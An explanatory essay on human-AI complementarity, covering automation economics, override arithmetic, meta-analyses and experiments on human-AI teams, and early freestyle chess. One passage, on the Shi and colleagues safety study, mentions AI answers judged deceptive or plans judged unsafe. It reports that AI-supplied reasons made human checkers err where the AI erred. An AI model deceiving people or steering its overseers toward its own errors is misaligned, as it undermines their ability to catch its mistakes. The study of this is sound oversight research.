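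Some economists reply that people will always have useful work because of comparative advantage: even if a machine is better at everything, it is still worth having people do the tasks at which they are least bad. The LessWrong post uses the example of horses, which comparative advantage did not save, to show that useful work may not pay enough to support whoever does it. Suppose a horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of freight (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor gives up 10 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it ploughs, while the horse gives up only 5, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor can haul 10 more ton-miles. But if those 10 ton-miles earn less than it costs to keep the horse, the farmer does better to get rid of it.

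The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, which made horses cheaper to feed, but not by enough to stop tractors from replacing them. This part of the comparison may be too pessimistic about people. The post's author concedes in the comments that advanced AI could lower the cost of living more broadly than tractors lowered the cost of keeping a horse.

Leontief's forecast has also not come true so far. American unemployment passed 10% in 1982 but has mostly been far lower since, and median real wages have not fallen. But horses remained in wide use through about 150 years of canals and railways before their numbers collapsed.

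The main reply to the comparison between workers and horses is that people have powers horses lack. Leontief made this reply in 1979, writing that "human beings are not horses; they can reason", and that in a democracy they can vote. He wanted shorter working hours, with public support for family incomes. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people can own the machines, and that they can revolt. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from oil revenues, $1,884 each in 2014, and a state could do something similar with profits from robots. But Brynjolfsson and McAfee acknowledge that the poorer half of any population has generally owned almost nothing, so most people would have to win such a dividend through politics.

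Digitopoly's *The ownership of the machines* (2014) points to another difference, that people are also consumers. A firm that replaces its workers still needs customers, and it loses some demand for its products if those workers lose their incomes. Businesses as a whole therefore have a reason to want people to have money, but this doesn't give any single firm a reason to hire anyone, and customers can spend dividends or state benefits instead of wages. Endless human wants don't guarantee demand for human labor either. Brynjolfsson and McAfee note that demand for transport grew enormously in the 20th century, but this didn't keep horses in work.

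Ownership, votes and spending power could therefore protect people's incomes, but they do not establish the labour claim that employers would still value people's work. Voters could also protect jobs directly, through a law that reserves certain tasks for people, but jobs that exist because of such a law would not be evidence that machines complement labour.

The desire for human company supports the labour claim. The economist Dietz Vollrath, quoted in DeLong's *Must-read* (2016), argues that people are apes, not horses, and that apes are social animals who will always find ways to pay one another for their company. Brynjolfsson and McAfee consider this the strongest reason to expect human labour to survive, and give restaurants, coaching, teaching and live sport as examples. It is a good reason to expect some paid work to remain, but how much, and at what wage, is much less clear. Brynjolfsson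 and McAfee doubt that there would be enough for everyone in the long run.

### How many cases are there?

People who say that every past wave of automation left workers better off are generalising from very few waves. A common list has four: steam power and textile machinery, the railways, electricity and the combustion engine, and computers. If nothing else were known, a simple rule from probability theory, Laplace's rule of succession, would put the chance that the next wave turns out like the previous n at

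(n + 1) / (n + 2)

With four good outcomes, the rule gives 5/6, or 83%. An American in 1900 could have counted three waves in which horses had kept their value (the canal, the railway and the telegraph), and the rule would have given an 80% chance that they would keep it through the next one.

The exact figure means little, because anyone can raise it by dividing history into more waves. Ten waves, for example, would give 92%. The figure also depends on when one judges a wave's outcome, as the British data for 1840 and 1900 show.

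A more serious problem is that the cases are not independent. In each wave, machines took over physical work or work with explicit rules, and people moved into work that needed language, judgement or dexterity. If that is why all four turned out well, they are closer to one case than to four, and they are weak evidence about machines that can also handle language and judgement.

Counting occupations instead of waves doesn't solve this. There are thousands of occupations, but what happened to the people in one depended on what machines could do in the others. Young women who could no longer become telephone operators became typists because typing still required people. If one machine had replaced both operators and typists in the same decade, those women could have fared very differently.

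Past forecasts give some reason to doubt anyone who confidently predicts when work will end. John Maynard Keynes predicted widespread technological unemployment in 1930, and a group of scientists and social theorists warned President Lyndon Johnson in 1964 that production would need less and less human labour. Employment fell steeply during the Great Depression, but in the long run the number of jobs grew after both warnings. However, these forecasters probably went wrong largely because they overestimated the machines of their time or how quickly better ones would arrive. Their mistakes don't show what would happen to jobs if machines became as capable as they expected.

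A forecast based on what particular machines can and cannot do is more useful than counting past waves of automation. In 2015, Brynjolfsson and McAfee made such a forecast, correctly judging that machines were unlikely to take over from human labour within a decade. They pointed out that people had far better common sense, were better at coming up with useful ideas in most fields, and could clear a restaurant table better than any robot.

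## When can a person improve on a more accurate machine?

The history of jobs and wages is relevant to the labour claim. The performance claim is that a person with AI gets better results than the AI alone. Whether that is true depends on what happens when the person and the AI disagree, and much of that question is a matter of arithmetic.

A person who reviews an AI's answers can change the score in only two ways: by correcting a wrong answer or by spoiling a right one. In all other cases the team is right exactly when the AI is, so those cases drop out of the comparison. This gives

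team accuracy − AI accuracy = share of cases corrected − share of cases spoiled

Suppose a person corrects 80% of an AI's errors but also overrides (rejects and replaces) 10% of its correct answers. The table shows what this person does to 1,000 answers from AIs of different quality.

| AI alone | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 160 | 80 | 88% |
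| 90% | 80 | 90 | 89% |
| 95% | 40 | 95 | 89.5% |
| 99% | 8 | 99 | 89.9% |

The person raises the accuracy of the weakest AI by 8 percentage points and lowers that of the 95% AI by 5.5. If the AI's error rate is e, the person corrects 0.8e of all cases and spoils 0.1(1 − e). These are equal when

e = 0.10 / (0.80 + 0.10) ≈ 11%

Below that error rate, the person's overrides do more harm than good, even though the person is as skilled as before. Two out of three overrides are right with the 80% AI, but fewer than one in three are right with the 95% AI, because it makes far fewer errors to catch and gives more right answers to mistake for errors.

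Real people's rates of catching errors and wrongly overriding correct answers would change as the AI became more accurate. Someone who sees that the AI has improved may overrule it less often, and the errors that remain may be harder to spot, or easier if they are bizarre. But to keep adding accuracy, the person would have to become much more selective about overruling the AI. Someone who still caught 80% of the errors could wrongly override only about 4% of the correct answers from a 95% accurate AI before doing more harm than good, and only about 0.8% of those from a 99% accurate AI.

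### Where useful corrections come from

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a good override in 1954. An equation might put the chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight at 90%, but anyone who hears that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the equation. That person has private information, meaning relevant information the machine was never given. Broken legs are rare, though, and someone who found a reason to overrule the equation every evening would be wrong nine times out of ten.

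Private information can be very valuable even when neither the person nor the machine is much use alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases, and each raises a false alarm for 1% of healthy patients. If only one of them has examined the patient and raises the alarm, the patient has a 6.5% chance of being ill. If both raise it, the chance is 83%, provided they rely on different evidence, such as a bedside examination and a database of past patients. If both had looked at the same X-ray, the second alarm would add much less.

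This advantage lasts only while the machine lacks the person's information. A doctor can type bedside examination results into the AI, and a hospital can install sensors. The doctor who supplies the facts still improves the result, but does so without overruling the machine.

People can also be better at interpreting the same evidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had 145 people and five image-recognition programs sort photographs distorted with visual noise into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven. All six people who saw certain pictures of cars and cats recognised them with high confidence, while at most one of the five programs did. The reverse was true for other pictures.

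In all these examples, whether the person can improve on the machine depends on error correlation, the degree to which the two are wrong on the same cases. The fraud reviewer in the earlier example judges 80% of 1,000 invoices correctly alone, and the AI judges 90% correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on only about 20 invoices, so the reviewer has the right answer to about 80 of the AI's 100 errors. If the reviewer is also wrong on all 100, the reviewer can't correct any of them.

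Low correlation between the reviewer's errors and the AI's makes synergy possible but doesn't guarantee it. If their errors are unrelated, they disagree about 260 invoices, and the AI is right about 180 of them. A reviewer who always overruled the AI would correct 80 wrong answers but replace 180 right ones with errors. To gain from the disagreements, someone has to know when the reviewer is right.

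Newer AI models do not necessarily make different errors than people do. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared people's predictions with those of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. The correlation between their errors was 0.96 on forecasting questions, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell in perfect step, and 0.22 on predicting the results of social science experiments. Byun and Wilder then tried prompts that told the model, for example, to argue against the obvious view or to correct for human error. Only one of the 12 reported combinations of prompt and task brought the correlation below zero.

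They also proved that if the errors are negatively correlated and the AI's predictions are at least somewhat informative, a person who doesn't know how good the AI is can still use it in a cautious way that is guaranteed to improve on their own judgement. If the correlation is positive, the same guarantee requires a better AI or a less accurate person. The guarantee covers only augmentation, so the result may still be less accurate than the AI alone.

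### How large a gap can a combination bridge?

Steyvers and colleagues used a statistical model, rather than a person, to weigh the two answers. The model learned from pictures with known labels how accurate people and programs were, how well their confidence predicted whether they were right, and how much they tended to agree. The correlation between a person and a program was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people or two programs.

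They set a harder test than synergy, requiring the mixed pair to beat both a pair of people and a pair of programs. The mixed pair passed only when the person and the program had similar accuracy, within what they call a "relatively narrow band" of differences. This band would still have limits even if the errors of people and programs were completely uncorrelated.

Their formula gives a rough estimate of the band's width. With the correlations they used for their prediction, a program that sorts 90% of pictures correctly needs a human partner who sorts about 69% correctly. Below that, a second program makes a better partner. If the person's errors were unrelated to the program's, about 36% would be enough.

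The formula gives a more favorable result when the combination is compared with the AI alone. By the same rough calculation, the partner who is right 69% of the time would raise the program's accuracy from 90% to about 93%. A combination with ideal weights never does worse than the better partner, because it can give a useless opinion no weight. A person can therefore be much less accurate than a machine and still improve the result. But setting those weights requires a record of how the two have performed on the same cases.

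### No free lunch

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved that nothing can fully substitute for such a record. They consider yes-or-no questions on which two or more agents, human or machine, each state a probability. The agents are calibrated, so 70% of the cases to which an agent gives a 70% chance turn out positive. A fixed rule then turns these probabilities into a yes or no.

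In this theorem, a rule is reliable if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate agent in every possible situation. The theorem states that every rule meeting even this standard, which seems very low, essentially always follows the same agent. The only real exception is when another agent states a probability of exactly 0% or 100%; even 99% is not enough. A calibrated agent is never wrong when it is completely certain, so it is safe to follow in that case.

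An invented example shows how two calibrated agents can mislead a sensible rule. A doctor and an AI assess 15 patients.

| Patients | Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Actually ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 4 |
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 0 |
| 1 | 30% | 80% | 0 |
| 9 | 30% | 30% | 3 |

Both are calibrated, since four of the five patients to whom each gives an 80% chance of illness are ill, as are three of the ten at 30%. Each alone classifies 11 patients correctly. A rule that follows whoever is more confident diagnoses illness in both of the patients they disagree about, and gets only 10 right. Averaging the two estimates gives the same result.

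Someone with past records could learn that when this doctor and this AI disagree, the patient is healthy. That rule diagnoses 12 patients correctly, which is synergy, but in another hospital it might do worse than either the doctor or the AI.

The theorem therefore shows that calibration alone can't guarantee successful collaboration, however rational the person is, but not that collaboration fails in any particular workplace. Peng and colleagues note that independent errors and data on how the agents behave together can help, but that a typical AI assistant which shows its user a probability guarantees neither.

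### Seven clinical studies

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out the conditions for synergy in a team that keeps every answer on which the person and the AI agree. When the team sides with the person in a disagreement, the AI must be wrong more often than right, and when the team sides with the AI, the person must be wrong more often than right. If the AI is the more accurate of the two, the first condition, which they call Human Correction, is enough by itself.

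They checked these conditions against data from seven clinical studies. In each, clinicians first gave their own diagnosis, then saw the AI's answer and made a final decision.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries on MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | No |
| Heart rhythms | 59% | 70% | 66% | No |
| Bleeding risk in the bowel | 73% | 83% | 78% | No |
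| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | No |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | Yes |
| Spinal fractures | 79% | 78% | 88% | Yes |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | Yes |

All seven studies show augmentation, but synergy appeared only in the three where the clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI. Where the AI was more accurate, Human Correction failed, and the team did better than the clinicians but worse than the AI.

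In the knee study, the radiologists' final decisions corrected 203 of the AI's 306 errors (66%) but changed 249 of its 1,242 right answers (20%) to wrong ones. By the formula above, people with those rates break even with an AI that is wrong 23% of the time. This AI was wrong only 20% of the time, so the radiologists' decisions were less accurate than the AI's. The specialists who judged colorectal lesions corrected a smaller share of their AI's errors (42%) but changed only 5.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. Their break-even point was about 12%, and their AI was wrong in 27% of cases, so they improved on it.

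Campagner and colleagues call the pattern a "dominance trap". They suggest that a strong AI can discourage people from intervening, so the team loses the corrections people could have made.

Their own counts don't fit this explanation well. In all four studies without synergy, the clinicians kept their original answer in most disagreements, from 68% in the heart study to 87% in the knee study. They intervened often, but the AI was right more often than they were. A simpler explanation, as in the worked example, is that a better AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to wrongly overrule. Seven studies are also too few to establish a general pattern, and five of them used a simulated AI.

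The potential for synergy was nevertheless large. In the knee study, the radiologist, the AI or both had the right answer in 95% of cases. In *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario (2026) argues for measuring teams against this figure, which is the score a team would get by always picking the better of the two answers. A team that only chooses between the answers cannot beat it. The actual team scored 77%, so the radiologists and the AI had plenty of complementary knowledge but a poor way of choosing between their answers.

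### Three ways to combine a person and a machine

In the clinical studies, a person saw the AI's answer and had the final say. A statistical formula can instead combine the two judgements, as in the experiment with the distorted pictures. The person and the AI can also divide the work, each handling different cases or parts of a case. The same person and AI can do better together than either would alone under one arrangement but not under another.

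A person with the final say can use context that no formula includes, such as the broken leg, but must also judge how much weight to give the AI's opinion. Amin and colleagues modelled one error in this judgment, in which people treat the AI's advice as independent confirmation when it rests partly on evidence they have already considered, and so count that evidence twice. In their model, the person and the AI together always do better than the AI alone if the person weights both opinions ideally, but double counting makes the pair do worse than the AI alone once the AI is accurate enough.

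How precise the AI must be to do better alone than with the person depends on how much of its evidence the person already knows. Precision is the inverse of the variance of the errors. In the version of the model that Amin and colleagues plot, if the person already knows a tenth of the AI's evidence, the AI has to be almost six times as precise as the person. At 45%, about one and a half times is enough, and above 75% the pair never achieves synergy. They conclude that AI alone will eventually outperform the pair if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. That conclusion assumes the AI can get enough of the relevant evidence.

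People can also give the AI too little weight. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found in an online fact-checking experiment that participants responded too weakly to the AI's predictions, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident.

The best policy Agarwal and colleagues found was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and to give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases rather than from showing people the prediction.

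The earlier arithmetic shows why this can work. Suppose the 95% AI gives low confidence scores to 100 of its 1,000 answers, including 40 of its 50 errors. The person who catches 80% of errors and spoils 10% of right answers now reviews only those 100.

| Who decides | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| Person reviews all 1,000 | 40 | 95 | 89.5% |
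| Person reviews the 100 uncertain answers | 32 | 6 | 97.6% |

The AI is wrong in 40% of the uncertain cases, which is far above the person's break-even point of 11%. It is wrong in only about 1% of the rest. Uncertain cases may be harder for people too, but accuracy would rise to 95.8% even if the person corrected only half of the AI's errors in them and spoiled a fifth of its right answers there.

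The division of work has to follow a real difference in ability. Ferrario summarises a 2022 result by Kate Donahue and colleagues, which applies when a team's error rate on each type of case lies between those of its two members. Such a team cannot achieve synergy if one member is at least as good as the other on every type, or if each member's error rate is the same on all types. An AI's confidence score would be useless for dividing the work if it were no lower for wrong answers than for right ones, however accurate the AI is on average.

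Either the person or the machine can decide which of them handles each case. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025), a person decides which cases to hand over and doesn't review what the machine does with them, like a driver who switches on a self-driving system. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a method that releases some of an AI's answers directly and sends the others to experts. The method aims to automate as much as possible while controlling the error rate among the released answers.

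Dividing the cases can preserve synergy even when the AI is much better than the person on average, as long as somebody can identify a group of cases in which the person is better. It also changes how much human work the team needs. In the example, the person improves on the AI by reviewing only a tenth of the cases, and should stop reviewing even those once a new version of the AI is wrong in fewer than 11% of them.

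## What do experiments on human-AI teams find on average?

Arithmetic can show when a person would improve on an AI, but finding out how often this happens takes experiments. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues statistically combined the results of experiments that had measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

Their search found 5,126 papers, of which 74 met their criteria. These 74 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, reported 106 experiments. Many experiments tested several versions of a team, which gave 370 comparisons in all. Some participants were doctors, and others were students or people doing small paid tasks online.

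To put such different results on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations:

g ≈ (team's average score − baseline's average score) / standard deviation of scores

The full formula also shrinks g slightly to correct a bias in small samples. A positive g means the team did better than the baseline.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
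|---|---|---|
| Team and people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team and the better partner | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – where people were the better partner | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where the AI was the better partner | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| – in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – in creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The last column gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If the range includes zero, there may be no real difference.

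Suppose people working alone average 70 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. If the results matched the overall averages, the team would score about 76 and the better partner working alone about 79. As in the invoice example, this would be augmentation without synergy, because the team would outscore people working alone but not the better partner.

### The stronger partner

The average combines gains in teams where the people outperformed the AI with losses in teams where the AI outperformed the people. The seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues examined showed the same pattern.

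Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with two tasks from a single study. Both tasks used the same interface, the same participant pool and an AI set to 73% accuracy.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was wrong in 27% of cases in both tasks. With the birds, people corrected 17 more answers per 100 than they spoiled, so they fixed at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors. With the hotel reviews, they spoiled four more answers per 100 than they corrected. On their own, people got 55% of the reviews right, when guessing would get 50%, so they had little basis for overruling the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

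Because of this split, the overall average depends heavily on which tasks and AI systems researchers chose. By a rough calculation, the average would be −0.23 if people had outperformed the AI in 31% of the comparisons, and zero if they had done so in 54%. As AI overtakes people on more tasks, the average can therefore fall even if people become no worse at using it, which counts against the claim that complementarity will last.

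The test is also slightly biased against teams, because researchers use the same noisy scores to decide which partner is better and to set the baseline. If a person and an AI are equally good, one of them will usually score higher by luck, and the team then has to beat that lucky score. This may account for part of the small average loss, but probably not for much of the loss of 0.54 where the AI was stronger.

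Combining people and AI also worked better in creation tasks, where participants produced something open-ended such as a text or an image, than in decision tasks, where they chose from a fixed set of options. The difference was statistically significant, but about 85% of the comparisons came from decision tasks. The gain in creation tasks is based on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally, because a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

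### Limits of the 2024 review

In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, so the review is good evidence about that arrangement but not about others. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (0.22), but the confidence interval, −0.42 to 0.87, includes zero.

The results also varied widely. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation in synergy reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular team would do. The tasks and arrangements studied may also differ from those in ordinary workplaces, where firms have run their own field experiments. Selective publication is a smaller worry, since journals would probably have favoured studies in which the team did best.

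The most serious limit of this evidence is its age. Most of the experiments used AI that classified or predicted, and none could have used a model released after June 2023. The losses may also have been fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the supervision of AI systems, notes that the review found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

Newer evidence doesn't support the idea that the losses faded. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) carried out a second meta-analysis, of generative AI only, which produces text, images or code. The two meta-analyses share almost no studies. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, teams did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But only 171 of those comparisons, from 54 experiments, also tested the AI alone. In these, teams did worse than the person or the AI, whichever did better alone (g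 = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

More than nine out of ten comparisons in this newer literature could not test for synergy. The experiments that could test for it may be unusual in other ways.

The loss of 0.35 is larger than the 0.23 in the first review, but the two intervals overlap, and the loss falls to 0.20 without eight outlying experiments, so we can't conclude that teams are falling further behind. Still, generative AI has not turned the average loss into a gain in the experiments sampled. The new review probably misses the newest models because it accepts only peer-reviewed papers, which can take a long time to appear.

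Teams did better relative to both people alone and the better partner alone when the person and the AI divided the work. This is consistent with the gain expected from giving people only the cases they handle well. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the result as a hypothesis for future experiments.

AI agents did nearly all the work for this second review. OpenAI models found the papers, screened them and extracted the numbers. An Anthropic model checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions based on titles and abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and it found no errors in the extracted averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked samples of the same size themselves, but they acknowledge that these checks were small and that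 different models can make the same mistakes.

### Feedback and explanations

People are unlikely to learn when to overrule an AI if they never find out which decisions were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review to see how much opportunity participants had to learn. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback. Only ten of the 74 gave any participants the right answer after each case.

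| Studies | Comparisons | Team and better partner (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| With feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Berger and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that synergy was higher in the studies with feedback. The probability was 97% among studies in which the AI also explained its answers, but feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations.

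The 2024 review found that explanations made no detectable difference on average. One possible reason, according to the reanalysis, is that they help some people and mislead others. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and only participants who are then shown the right answer can gradually learn to recognize the AI's bad explanations.

This evidence is correlational. None of the studies compared participants who were given feedback with participants who were denied it, so the studies with feedback may have had higher synergy for another reason, such as tasks that were easier to learn. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, adding each of the other factors from the 2024 review in turn, and the direction of the association with feedback stayed the same. But the most encouraging figure comes from only 24 comparisons, and its interval includes zero. Max Planck Institute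 for Human Development's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, a press release from October 2026, suggests that the earlier verdict was "overly pessimistic". That may be right, but showing it would require experiments that vary the feedback.

In three studies for which Berger and colleagues had case-by-case data, participants learned to side with a more accurate AI when they had useful signals to learn from. Siding with the AI more often brings the team's score closer to the AI's, but a person who always sides with it can only match its score. To do better, people have to learn which of its answers to reject.

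Outside the laboratory, feedback is often late or missing. An insurance assessor who wrongly rejects an honest claim may never find out that it was honest. Berger and colleagues write that people learn well from prompt, accurate feedback and poorly when it is noisy or delayed.

### A team that won

An inventory game provides one of the clearest examples of synergy with a recent language model. In a classroom experiment from *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 participants decided how much stock to order in each period. Demand came from sales records of the clothing retailer H&M. Players earned a profit on every item sold and paid to store what was left over.

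Players had help from a standard ordering formula and, in some rounds, from a language model that received the formula's recommendation and could depart from it. Each player managed three products, each under a different arrangement. A score of 1 would mean meeting all demand with no stock ever left over.

| Who placed the orders | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Language model, using the formula | 0.482 |
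| Person, using the formula | 0.466 |
| Person, using the formula and the model's advice | 0.534 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

To test for synergy, Baek and colleagues compared the human-AI team with whichever did better alone on each product, people or the model. These baselines averaged 0.484. The team scored 0.534, about 10% higher, and the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

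The players counted as "human alone" in this comparison had the formula's recommendation. The result still holds if they would have done worse without it. But the formula by itself scored well below them, so it may have lowered some of their scores.

An average can also show synergy when no individual team achieves it. Suppose an AI scores 50, and working alone, half of the people score 40 and the other half score 60. If the weaker people copy the AI and the stronger ones ignore it, the teams average 55, which is higher than the 50 that both the AI and the average person score alone. Yet no team has scored higher than its better member would have alone.

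To find out whether this had happened, Baek and colleagues would have needed each player's score on the same product both with and without the model, but each player managed it only once. They proved that the two groups' scores still set a minimum for the share of people who do better in a team. If 70% of people would score below some level using the better of their own judgement and the AI's, but only 40% of teams score below it, then at least 30% of people must do better in a team. The minimums for the three products were 30%, 36% and 60%.

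So copying and ignoring can't explain the whole result. But individuals' average gain was clearly positive for only one of the three products. It was slightly negative for the product with the 30% minimum, so the other players must have lost at least as much in total as the winners gained.

The players improved on the model mostly by using information that was also available to it. They reacted faster to jumps in demand, knew that blazers sell better in autumn than in summer, and realised when an order had gone missing. The formula went on counting lost orders as stock in transit, and the model sometimes followed it. A model that made better use of the same information could remove much of the players' advantage. The models that Baek and colleagues evaluated, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, were smaller and cheaper than the strongest of their time.

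After each order, players could also see what demand had been, a kind of feedback that most earlier experiments lacked. The division of work mattered too. When the model placed the orders and people only gave it occasional guidance, the team scored no better than the model alone.

### Mixed results elsewhere

People can also help by making an AI's search less repetitive. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) describes games in which players guessed at a hidden word and saw how close in meaning each guess was. After ten guesses, the next player took over and received the best guess so far. Groups that mixed people with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, averaged 87.8, compared with 65.3 for AI-only groups. The mixed groups also did better than human-only groups, although the human-only groups had caught up by the final rounds.

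The AI nearly always tried words close to the best guess it had received, even when that guess was poor. Only 37% of the words in its games were distinct, compared with 58% in the mixed games. People jumped to new areas when they were making no progress, which gave the AI better places to search. Combining Gemini with a second AI model, GPT-5.1, raised the score only to 72.8, so people contributed something that the second model did not.

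The score in these games showed immediately which guess was best, so nobody had to decide whether to overrule anyone, which is the step where many human-AI teams fail.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI's plan was unsafe or its answer deceptive, drawn from tasks chosen to be difficult for current models. The majority answer of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. Choosing the right answer whenever either the human majority or Claude Sonnet had it would have given 78.0%.

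The researchers then showed people three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons, in random order. People's accuracy fell slightly, to 61.7%. It rose by 7 percentage points on the questions Sonnet got right by itself, but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on those Sonnet got wrong. The help made people more likely to be right where Sonnet was right and wrong where it was wrong, so they were less useful as a check on it.

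In a second method, Google's Gemini broke each question into parts and asked people about the uncertain ones. This raised people's accuracy to 64.5%, about one point above Gemini alone, a difference that could easily be chance. Shi and colleagues also tried 260 set-ups for choosing automatically between a human and an AI answer. People had one of these two kinds of help in half of the set-ups and no help in the other half. Even with the best rule for each set-up, chosen after the results were in, the combinations averaged 0.3 points below the better single source.

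In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found much the same with GPT-5 Mini on questions about science, facts, long documents and deception. The AI alone scored 68.9%, and automatically combining its answers with people's scored 69.3%. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which questions those were. On a set of 122 questions where the AI was least confident, people who saw its two most likely answers scored 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the AI alone, a difference of less than one question.

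In another small study, AI models did worse with a human partner than with another AI because the people had to put a picture into words. Virdi and Pu (2026), in *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation*, showed participants a simple web page layout and asked them to describe it to an AI, which tried to reproduce it. The copies scored about 0.93 out of 1 for similarity when Claude Opus 5 gave the instructions, and 0.75 when people did. People described the order of the boxes almost as well as the models did, but were much worse at giving their exact proportions. With only six participants, this is little more than an anecdote, and people might have done far better if they could have dragged the boxes into place.

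### Is the best worker the best helper?

Most experiments use the same AI system as both the person's assistant and the baseline. But the model that does a task best by itself may not be the best assistant.

*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested models on seven realistic work tasks, both doing each task themselves and writing advice for a weaker worker who then did it. A panel of AI judges compared the results without knowing which model had contributed. On five of the seven tasks, the model that did the best work was not the one that gave the best advice. On three tasks the worker did best with no advice, and on average only one model's advice was better than none.

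The "workers" in CentaurBench, however, were weaker AI models. People may be better at ignoring bad advice, or worse at following long instructions, so the helpers could rank differently with human workers.

There is some evidence from real users. *ChatBench*, a Microsoft study, reports that an AI's accuracy when working alone did not predict how accurate people were when they used it, and that the two differed significantly in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. But *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* found that people gained more from GPT-4o than from Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. (What it calls "synergy" is closer to augmentation.) A much more capable model probably does give better help, but one with only a small lead on a benchmark may not.

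This makes the performance claim harder to test fairly. A team might outperform its AI assistant working alone but do worse than another model that gives poor advice but does the task better by itself. A firm deciding whether to keep people on a task should therefore compare its best team with the best AI it could use without them, even if the team uses a different model.

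## How long did human-computer teams stay ahead in chess?

Chess players have pitted human-computer teams against the strongest unaided machines for long enough to show how a team's advantage can change.

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. The next year Kasparov tried playing with a computer. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes his match in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each player had a computer running a chess engine, a program that searches through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier.

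Kasparov attributed the result to the computers cancelling his advantage in calculating tactics. The match couldn't show whether either pair played better than its computer, because no computer played alone.

### Two amateurs with three computers

Computers could first enter without human partners in 2005, when the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. A team in which a person could consult and overrule the program became known as a centaur. According to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*, six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers, and only one was a computer playing alone. A grandmaster with a weaker machine "completely outclassed" that computer. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, failed to qualify.

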